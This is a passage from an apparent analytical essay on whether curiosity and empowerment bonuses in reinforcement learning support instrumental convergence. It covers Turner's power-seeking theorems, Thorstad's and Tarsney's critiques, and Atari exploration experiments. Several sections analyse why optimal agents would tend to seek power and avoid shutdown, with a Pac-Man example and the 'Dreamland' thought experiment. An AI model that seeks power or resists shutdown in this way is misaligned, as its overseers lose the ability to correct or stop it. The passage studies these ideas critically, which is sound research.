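These conversions can weaken a bonus where agents need it most. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried three methods of preserving the best policy in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. None did better than ordinary random network distillation, but their new method did. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would change which action ranks highest in the agent's own estimates. The adjusted bonus need not be potential-based. This is compatible with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because their result concerns a fixed bonus that must preserve the best policy in every environment, whereas the new method uses estimates of task reward in the current environment.

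### From a useful bonus to a planner's subgoal

If a bonus raises an agent's task reward, then some of the behaviour it encouraged must have helped with the task. A planner with an accurate model and enough computing power would do at least as well, but it might use a different method. Arbital illustrates this with another plane ticket. A $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is better than no ticket, but it isn't part of the best plan if a $400 ticket would also get the traveller there. Similarly, a curiosity bonus may help a robot find the exit by getting it to try every corridor, but a planner with a map would have no reason to explore and would walk straight out.

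The inference is stronger when the planner is missing the same information as the learner. In the two-option example, neither the planner nor the agent with a bonus knows how much reward the second option gives, and both try it when at least two steps remain. A successful curiosity bonus is therefore some evidence that a planner in the same position would seek information too. It doesn't show how much information the planner would seek, or that the planner would keep looking after finding what it needed.

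The example's arithmetic doesn't depend on whether engineers have ever built a curiosity bonus. It supports the pursuit claim directly, but only for agents that are uncertain, have time to use what they learn and take their own future learning into account. Engineering can add evidence about how often real tasks resemble the example, with information that is worth the effort of collecting it. A failed bonus is weak evidence that such tasks are rare, since an agent that already explores as much as it should gains nothing from one.

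Human curiosity is the closest parallel for the lasting-drive claim. Arbital observes that an AI that cared only about making paperclips would work out how many more paperclips a fact might bring, whereas people often just want to know. The article attributes this separate drive to natural selection, which worked for a long time on animals that learned by reinforcement before any of them could plan. Sorg's work suggests a reason to build in such a drive deliberately, since an agent with limited abilities may serve its designer better with a reward that differs from the designer's own. But that agent would seek information because someone rewarded it for doing so, and the plane-ticket argument shows that a planner doesn't need such a reward to seek information.

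## Whether control rewards measure what the power-seeking theorems measure

Engineers use empowerment to reward agents for control, while theorists use POWER to predict which agents would seek control without such a reward. The two formulas rank situations in the same order in many simple worlds, but not in all of them, so a robot that benefits from an empowerment bonus is not necessarily evidence about POWER. Even where the rankings agree, the theorems' predictions depend on the assumption that the agent acts optimally.

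### How well an agent could do, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. They then ask how well the agent could do from state $s$ if it pursued $R$ perfectly, and average the answer over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

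$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of $s$ under the best policy for $R$, with discount factor $\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average, so the result stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

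Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with $k$ doors and must go through one of them. Each door leads to a room that the agent can never leave, and each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the room with the highest reward, which is $k/(k+1)$ on average. The agent's one-step empowerment in the corridor is $\log_2 k$.

| Doors | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
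| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

Empowerment and POWER both rise with every extra door, so they rank the corridors in the same order, but they rise at different rates. Going from 100 doors to 200 adds one bit of empowerment but only about 0.005 to POWER. How fast POWER rises also depends on which goals go into the average. If each goal rewards just one state out of 1,000, picked at random, POWER with $k$ doors is $k/1000$, so doubling the number of doors doubles it. An engineer who adds empowerment to a task reward has to fix how many points each bit is worth, and no single value suits both kinds of goal.

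POWER also includes some luck, meaning reward the agent would get whatever it did. The agent with one door has no choice, yet its POWER is 0.5. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticizes POWER because a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing. If every goal in the average gave a certain locked room a reward of 0.9, that room would have more POWER than the three-door corridor. Empowerment avoids this problem because its formula contains no goals. For the same reason, as the paper also notes, a loss of empowerment doesn't measure how much less someone can get of what they want.

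### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy for its reward function. The theorem concerns how many reward functions make seeking power optimal, so it doesn't require the agent to have any particular goal.

Suppose an agent can go left into room A or right into a hall that leads to rooms B and C. It can't leave a room once inside, and it maximizes only its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms. Going left is best in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

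The general version concerns the permutations of a reward function, which are all the ways of reassigning its numbers to different states. The long-run outcomes available through one action must include a copy of those available through another, where a copy is the same set of outcomes after swapping some pairs of states. The two sets of outcomes must also share no states with the agent's other worthwhile outcomes. When both conditions hold, every reward function has at least as many permutations that favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for POWER. A state whose possible futures include a copy of another state's futures has at least as much POWER as that other state under most permutations.

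Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, like room A. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. They illustrate this with a position in *Pac-Man* where moving left leads to death, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Staying alive there is best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's points.

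The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. In one small environment from the paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is best for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions. An agent in the northern state can reach everything worth having in the north-east and more, but for most goals going north first is a detour.

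This happens because POWER averages how much the agent can achieve, whereas the theorem concerns how many goals favour an action. "Useful for most goals" could mean either. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the detour shows why the choice of account matters.

### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

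Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes environments where empowerment gives odd results and POWER doesn't. One problem is that empowerment needs a fixed horizon, the number of steps to look ahead. For example, a ferry captain sails from the home port to one of two islands each day and must return the next. With a one-day horizon, the captain has two possible destinations and 1 bit of empowerment. With a two-day horizon, empowerment is zero, because the ferry will be back at port whatever the captain does. Empowerment keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as the horizon grows. POWER settles at 7/12, because in the long run the captain spends half the time at port, with an average reward of 1/2, and half at the better island, with an average of 2/3.

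The other problem is that the usual formula for empowerment counts the states an agent can end up in but not the paths to them. Suppose one restaurant offers two set menus, soup then fish or salad then pie, and another lets diners combine either starter with either main course. Both offer two starters and two mains, so a diner's empowerment is 1 bit at either restaurant, whether measured one step ahead or two. Only the second restaurant can satisfy someone who wants soup and pie. If each dish is worth a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1, a diner's best meal is worth 1.23 on average with set menus and 1.33 with free choice.

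Turner suggests fixing this by measuring how much the agent can influence the whole sequence of states. The restaurants then have 1 bit and 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure of this kind but lets each action depend on what has happened so far, and the result is always at least as large as the older measure. The disagreement therefore comes from a fault in one version of empowerment, not from a deep difference between the two ideas.

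A more lasting difference is what agents do with control once they have it. Suppose the agent in the three-door corridor can also stay where it is. It now has four places to choose from, so its POWER is 4/5 and its empowerment is 2 bits. With random rewards, the best place is one of the three rooms for three out of four goals. An optimal agent with one of those goals enters that room and can't leave, which reduces its POWER to 1/2 and its empowerment to zero. An agent rewarded only for empowerment stays in the corridor, just as the agent with the full empowerment bonus never settled at the charger. For the optimal agent, control is an instrumental goal, so it gives control up when that serves its terminal goal.

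POWER can overstate what an agent with limited knowledge can achieve. In another of Turner's examples, an agent chooses between two halls, each with an enormous number of actions. In the left hall, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right hall, nearly every action leads to the same outcome, but two actions lead to two others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent learning by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so it can expect a reward of only 1/2 in the right hall.

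Turner therefore defines a second version of POWER, which replaces the perfect policy with the best one the agent knows. At first the agent acts at random and has a POWER of 1/2. Once it can reach the three easy outcomes, its POWER is 3/4. If it learned to reach all five, its POWER would be 5/6. The agent gains POWER without moving, just by learning what its actions do. This is the clearest formal link between control and the other two things engineers reward, curiosity and competence, because information and skill both raise this version of POWER.

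In practice, control rewards are probably closer to the second version than to the first. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that true empowerment takes so much computation that it often has to be approximated. An agent that estimates empowerment from its own model of the world will prefer the left hall, since its model doesn't include the two special actions on the right.

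### The claim that an ideal agent maximises empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) propose a much more direct connection in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. If they are right, an ideal agent that pursues ordinary reward also maximises something very like the engineers' control reward.

The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI, a later variant by Elliot Catt and colleagues, replaces exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It keeps a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, weighted towards those that predict its actions well.

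Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that replaces a distribution too hard to compute with an approximation, $q$. Hayashi and Takahashi derive the equation

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*_i \,\middle\|\, \zeta_i\right)\right] + \mathcal{I},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is variational empowerment, $\mathcal{I}$ is empowerment, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The sum runs over the agent's next few actions. Each divergence is zero when $\zeta$ matches $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the divergences shrink, and $\mathcal{E}$ rises towards $\mathcal{I}$. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an agent improving its policy also maximises its empowerment, and that power-seeking can therefore come from an intrinsic drive as well as from the pursuit of reward.

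But the maximum in this equation is over $q$, the method of estimation, not over the states the agent could move to, so the equation gives the agent no reason to prefer a state with more possible actions. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without changing $\mathcal{I}$. For example, an agent in a locked cell with only one possible action quickly learns the optimal policy. The divergence falls to zero, and variational empowerment reaches its maximum, which is 0 bits.

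The derivation also uses the optimal policy as the distribution of the agent's actions, whereas empowerment takes a maximum over all possible distributions. The results can be very different, because if the optimal policy always picks the same action, the agent's choice conveys no information, however many other actions it could have taken.

Hayashi and Takahashi added the divergence term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions, with a weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back the original agent. The proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI comes from the earlier work and doesn't need the term. The new rule refers to the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that they also assume unlimited computing power, a true environment that is among the agent's hypotheses, and a practical way to approximate empowerment.

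They also give an informal example in which an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both offer the same short-term reward. They say an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first because it has "greater potential for discovering valuable future strategies". An agent that cared only about future reward would have the same good reason to prefer it, so the example supports ordinary instrumental convergence rather than a separate drive.

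### Thorstad's gap between useful and pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks there is an earlier problem, in the inference in Bostrom's definition. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates two claims that Bostrom joins with "implying". He calls them Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and they correspond closely to the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Thorstad also sets out a third, much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for existential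 catastrophe need this claim, and he finds that neither informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues establishes it.

One of his objections to the theorem is that counting permutations doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. If he added blackmail and murder to the list of options, most permutations would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit any of them.

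Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and replaces room A in the example with rooms A, B and C. The best of the 102 resting places is then in Dreamland for 98% of permutations. If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, designers have an easy way to make agents effectively switch themselves off. If capable agents would instead see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and this also applies to the original argument about shutdown.

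Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to choose good reward functions. But they suspect it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the approach beyond optimal agents to a range of models that includes choices informed by learning. The important property is that changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. Turner argues that useful training processes often have this property because developers want to be able to train for many different tasks.

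This is a fair answer to the complaint that permuted goals are merely made up, because training could really have produced some of them. But to turn a count of goals into a probability, we would still need to know how often real training produces each kind.

Thorstad's own evidence on that point is thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but not what a model would do in the middle of a long task.

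### Tarsney's answer, and its limits

The philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to supply some of the missing support in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which partly replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random in a weak sense. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, every range of utilities is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

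In this framework, a position consists of all the lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. Tarsney proves several results about what such an agent will choose:

- If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger one.
- If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it.
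- If the larger set contains the smaller one only after relabelling the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger. It is strictly more likely to do so if the larger set extends the relabelled one in every direction.

Information fits the first pattern. An agent can always ignore free information and act as it would have anyway, so free information never removes an option and may add some. Survival also fits, as long as the agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

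These results do connect power's usefulness to its pursuit, but only for an agent whose utility function already includes everything it cares about. In Thorstad's bank example, robbing the bank isn't a gain in power in Tarsney's first sense, because it rules out every outcome in which nobody robbed the bank. Thorstad and Tarsney therefore disagree less than it seems. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always rule out some possibilities, so positions are rarely related in the simple ways his strongest results require.

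He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all such agents. This matters for control rewards because empowerment ranks all positions by giving each a number. An example has four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows Tarsney's construction for an agent that dislikes only one outcome and an agent that likes only one, along with two general measures.

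| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average best result over uniformly random utilities | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |

The first position has twice the empowerment of the second. An agent that is easy to please also prefers the first, because it mainly needs to avoid the one bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please prefers the second, and the two are equally good on average over uniformly random goals. So an agent that values control only as a means may choose the position with less empowerment, and we can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

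The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who also studied agents with random desires, reached a similarly inconclusive result. He found biases both for and against power-seeking plans, and said he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision.

Tarsney thinks an agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could do no better than absolute power, and would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive. It might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get either. In a world of many competing powers, where no agent could hope for that much power, convergence may be little help in predicting behaviour. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion,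 each has absolute power over the toppings.

### What a successful control reward is evidence for

If an empowerment bonus raised scores on fifty unrelated tasks, that would be good evidence that positions with many reachable outcomes tend to be good places from which to pursue those fifty goals. In Turner's terms, these positions would have high POWER when the average is taken over goals that engineers actually set. This would add to the theorems by replacing a count of permuted rewards with a sample of such goals.

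All of that supports the usefulness claim. To get from usefulness to pursuit, the theorems assume that the agent chooses optimally for its goals, and fifty successful bonuses don't make that assumption any more likely to be true of a trained agent. The bonuses also don't show whether the agent's other goals would hold it back, as Thorstad's do at the bank, or whether it would still seek control when that means giving up something else, as it usually does outside Tarsney's simplest cases. An experiment that tested the pursuit claim would therefore have to leave out the bonus and make the agent give up something else to gain control.

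## The reply that the bonuses only speed up learning from sparse rewards

Fifty successful bonuses might be better evidence about how machines learn than about what is worth having. When task reward is sparse, a bonus gives the agent something to learn from until it finds the task reward, which then takes over. On this view, a curiosity bonus could help an agent learn nearly any task, as training wheels help nearly any beginner cyclist, without showing that a skilled agent would want what the bonus rewards.

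Some engineers describe their own bonuses this way. In their large study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning works well when rewards are dense, and that intrinsic rewards generally shouldn't help in that case.

If the reply is right, bonuses should help mainly where task reward is sparse. They should fade as the agent learns, and the agent should lose nothing once they are gone. Other ways of exploring should also be able to replace them, because the agent needs varied experience from any source.

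### Random search in a chain of states

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a chain of $N$ states. One action moves it a state forward and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is in the last state. An agent that picks actions at random has to make $N-1$ forward moves in a row. Let $E_k$ be the average number of steps it needs to make $k$ in a row. It first has to make $k-1$ in a row and then take one more step, and half the time that step sends it back to begin again:

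$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k = 2E_{k-1} + 2 = 2^{k+1} - 2.$$

Reaching the last state therefore takes $2^N - 2$ steps on average, so each extra state roughly doubles the time. An agent that usually takes the action that looks best is no faster, because no action looks better than another until the agent has found the reward.

With a simple count bonus, the agent gets one point the first time it tries each action in each state and nothing after that. It remembers where each action led and heads for the nearest untried one. In the worst case, it tries the reset first in every new state. In state $k$ it then takes one step to be sent back, $k-1$ steps to return and one step to move on. Over states $1$ to $N-1$, this adds up to $(N-1)(N+2)/2$ steps.

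| States in the chain | Random actions, average steps | Count bonus, most steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 54 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 209 |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 1,274 |

The agent has $2N$ actions to try, so it can collect at most $2N$ points of bonus. Once it has tried them all, only the task reward is left.

### Bonuses that come with a guarantee

In a noisy world one try isn't enough, and several groups have worked out how long a bonus should last. R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, makes the agent assume that any action it has tried fewer than a set number of times leads to the highest possible reward. The agent keeps trying such actions until it reaches the threshold, then uses what it has measured. MBIE-EB, by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman, adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for an action the agent has tried $n$ times. Zico Kolter and Andrew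 Ng proposed $\beta/(n+1)$ in 2009. Sorg replaces the count with the agent's uncertainty:

$$\hat{R} = \beta_R\,\sigma_R + \beta_T\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_{T(s')}}.$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the action's reward, and $\sigma_{T(s')}$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs about the probability of landing in state $s'$. Both shrink to zero as evidence accumulates, no matter how random the world is.

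All four methods have proofs that, with high probability, the agent does nearly as well as a benchmark on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows polynomially with the size of the environment, whereas random search in the chain takes exponentially long. Kolter and Ng's benchmark is an ideal Bayesian learner, which works out in advance how every possible observation would change its beliefs and plans accordingly, like the planner in the two-option example. Sorg's benchmark is the best policy for the true environment.

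Nobody can compute the ideal Bayesian plan except in tiny problems. Sorg's agent plans as if its beliefs will never change, and the bonus compensates for the value of learning, which such a plan ignores. If the agent starts with no assumptions linking one action to another, the bonus shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This nearly matches the MBIE-EB bonus, which Strehl and Littman did not derive as an approximation to Bayesian learning. If the agent knows the world is deterministic, the bonus for an action vanishes after one try, as it did in the chain.

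Sorg tested the bonuses on a five-state chain where the reset action earned 0.2, moving forward at the far end earned 1, and each action had the other's effect 20% of the time. The table shows total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 trials. An agent that already knew the best policy would earn 3,677 on average.

| What the agent knows at the start | No bonus | $\beta/(n+1)$ | $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ | Sorg's bonus |
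|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that links one action to another | 3,078 | 3,430 | 3,462 | 3,465 |
| Everything except how often each of the two actions slips | 3,257 | 3,642 | 3,642 | 3,637 |
| Everything except a single slip rate | 3,642 | 3,645 | 3,645 | 3,645 |

Sorg's bonus added 387 points for the least informed agent and only 3 for the best informed, which is well within the margin of error. We would expect this if the bonus only sped up learning. An agent that starts out knowing a great deal, such as a pretrained language model, might need no bonus.

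The guarantees are a poor guide to how quickly a bonus fades in practice. For this chain, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 5% chance of failure, Sorg's proof requires a $\beta_T$ of about 12,000, though no task reward exceeds 1. The agent would have to try an action about 46 million times before that bonus fell below 1. In his experiments, Sorg instead searched for the weight that gave the best score.

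His other experiment fits the reply less well. An agent with one arrow explores a cave of sixteen squares to find and shoot a monster while avoiding pits. It can smell the monster from the next square and feel a breeze from the pits. It earns 1 for shooting the monster and loses 0.01 for every other step. The monster and the pits move between episodes, so what the agent learns about their positions doesn't carry over, but it knows the correct odds from the start. It averaged 0.27 per episode without a bonus, 0.29 with either count bonus, and 0.51 with Sorg's bonus.

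That bonus got the agent to use its only life to find out where the monster was, which a good enough planner would have done without the bonus. It wasn't speeding up training over many lives. When Sorg gave the count bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ a large weight, the agent did very badly because it spent most of its time on safe moves that gave it no information, such as turning in circles. So an agent gained a lot from seeking information relevant to its beliefs about the cave, but almost nothing from seeking novelty for its own sake.

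### Where bonuses raised scores in Atari games

For several years the main evidence came from *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first points, a player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). A standard deep-learning agent that made occasional random moves still scored 0 after 200 million frames. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues used pseudo-counts to raise its score to 6,600.

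Burda and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018. Without a curiosity bonus, agents never found the goal in a nine-room maze. The bonus also raised scores in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, even though the researchers hadn't tuned its weight.

These results came from different learning algorithms, trained for different lengths of time. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) gave four curiosity bonuses to the same strong learner, Rainbow, and ran it on 60 games. They also tested two methods without a bonus: occasional random moves, and noisy networks, which add adjustable noise to the agent's neural network to vary its choices. The table shows some average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training.

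| Game | Random moves | Random network distillation | Pseudo-count | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* (sparse) | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,493 |
| *Gravitar* (sparse) | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 904 |
| *Venture* (sparse) | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,220 |
| *Asterix* | 5,722 | 6,489 | 4,959 | 13,982 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 4,433 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 62 | 5 | 64 |

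By the end of training, three of the four bonuses had reached about 5,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, well ahead of both methods without a bonus. In the six other games with sparse rewards, the bonuses did no better than random moves, and in *Gravitar* they did clearly worse. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. Tuning two of the bonuses on a different set of games didn't change this. Only noisy networks gave a fairly consistent improvement.

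So sparse reward was not enough for a bonus to help. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow already provided part of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays the instructive parts more often, so it can learn from a rare event without a reward for going back to it. The six games were considered hard because an older, weaker agent had failed at them. This supports the idea that something else can replace a bonus. But the reply also implies that any remaining gains should be largest in the hard games, and they weren't, except in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

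The result does more damage to the argument from engineering. Premise 3 says that agents trained with these rewards learned useful behaviour, and it supports the usefulness claim more strongly the more tasks it holds for. Here four well-known bonuses, tried on 60 tasks under equal conditions, made a large difference on one task and no consistent difference on the rest.

Better-designed bonuses may get better results. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) tests a bonus that rewards an agent where several copies of its value estimates disagree. This bonus beat the others tested across 49 Atari games when all used the same method to update those estimates. Its average size rose quickly when the agent began to explore, then fell gradually as the copies came to agree, much as we would expect if the reply is right.

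Bonuses can also fade before an agent has learned the game. Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, and in the hard games only random network distillation gained from the extra time, and only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some scores fell. The researchers think that agents which had stopped making progress used up the novelty within their reach, so their bonus faded and they were then worse off than agents making random moves.

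### Exploring from a saved position

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call intrinsic reward "nearly always a consumable resource" and blame this for many failures. They imagine an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, wanders by chance into the eastern one and explores all of that. Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path there and has probably forgotten the way. A second problem is that returning to a distant spot takes a long, exact sequence of moves, which agents' random exploratory moves tend to disrupt.

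The Go-Explore method has no curiosity reward. The program shrinks each game screen to a tiny grey image, treats screens with the same image as one place, and keeps a list of every place it has reached. It picks a place from the list, restores the game to that point and makes random moves, adding any new places it finds. Afterwards it trains an agent on the best recorded runs, so the agent can cope when the game doesn't go exactly as before.

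Agents trained with a later version of Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for the average human player. In *Pitfall*, where no earlier method had scored any points under the same rules, they averaged 6,954. The paper also compares Go-Explore directly with a count bonus, using a simulated robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. An agent with a count bonus, using the same division into places, never earned a reward, even with fifty times as much experience. It learned to touch the object but not to grasp it reliably.

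This works in the chain because remembering how to get back saves nearly all the steps, with or without a reward for novelty. Suppose an agent always returns to the farthest state it has reached and then picks an action at random. On average it is sent back once from each state, so it takes $(N-1)(N+2)/2$ steps to reach the end, or 209 for twenty states. That equals the upper limit for the agent with the count bonus. If a simulator can restore the farthest state instantly, the average drops to 38.

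Go-Explore is therefore strong evidence that other methods can replace a curiosity bonus. But it still relies on novelty, because the program keeps every new place and is more likely to pick places it has rarely visited. Ecoffet and colleagues moved the preference for novelty out of the agent's reward and into the program that collects its training data. This matters a good deal for the pursuit claim because information-seeking was valuable here, yet the trained agent was not directly rewarded for it.

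There are many other substitutes. Amin and colleagues sort exploration methods into families, including optimism about untried actions, planning that treats exploration itself as the problem to solve, and acting on a guess about the world drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a fixed random component to each of several networks so that they disagree about unfamiliar places, and reports that this could determine whether an agent explored *Montezuma's Revenge* successfully. With ordinary bonuses, an agent has to visit a place before it learns that the place carries a bonus. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by raising the agent's value estimates for places it has never seen, without needing an extra reward.

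### Whether agents that score well have explored more

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded seven kinds of agent playing three Atari games, and five of them playing Minecraft, for 2.1 billion steps in total. Some agents pursued the task reward, some a curiosity reward and some both, while one moved at random and one did nothing. From the recordings they calculated how varied each agent's screens were (input entropy), how much it could have learned about the game's workings (information gain) and how far its choices had determined the next screen. They call this last measure empowerment, but it measures the control an agent used, whereas Klyubin and colleagues measured the control it had available.

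They also measured how much each agent's screens overlapped with those of human players. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together.

| Measure | Correlation with similarity to human play | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Agents that explored more and controlled more generally scored higher, but the do-nothing agent came last on every measure, which tends to raise all of these correlations.

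The three measures correlated with task reward at 0.48 to 0.91 in *Breakout*, where points come often, but only at 0.00 to 0.19 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they are rare. This looks like the opposite of what we would expect if curiosity mattered most where reward is sparse, as the reply assumes. With only seven agents per game, the correlations are not statistically significant, but the separate scores suggest an explanation.

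| Agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Task reward | Input entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0003 | 7.18 | 0.14 |
| Prediction-error bonus only | 0.0000 | 7.91 | 0.26 |
| Random network distillation only | 0.22 | 8.44 | 0.17 |
| Random network distillation and task reward | 4.24 | 7.49 | 0.14 |

The best agent needed its curiosity bonus, because the agent with only the task reward scored almost nothing. But the best agent saw less variety than the agent with the same bonus and no task reward, probably because it found the points and then went back for them instead of looking for something new. The agent with the most empowerment scored zero.

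Human players' screens looked more like those of exploratory agents than those of high-scoring ones. People may explore a game because they enjoy it, which would fit the evidence that curiosity is built into people. Matusch and colleagues caution that they don't know what instructions the players received.

### Why a shortcut to information works

Even if every experiment had confirmed the reply's predictions, the usefulness claim would survive, because the reply relies on it. Frequent feedback doesn't by itself make up for a sparse task reward. In the chain, a bonus for pressing reset could arrive at every step, but it would keep the agent in the first state forever. The count bonus works because it rewards the agent for finding out where each action leads, which the agent needs to know even after the bonus is removed.

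The same bonus also serves different goals. With the bonus unchanged, the agent finds a reward placed in any of the twenty states within 209 steps. In a larger example, Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as the only reward, then moved them to the second level, where they explored better than agents starting from scratch. On the third level, which has a different colour scheme, only one of the two versions they tried kept an advantage. None of these agents had a task reward, so the bonus can't just have been speeding up the learning of a task. It had taught them skills they could use elsewhere, though neighbouring levels of the same game are fairly similar.

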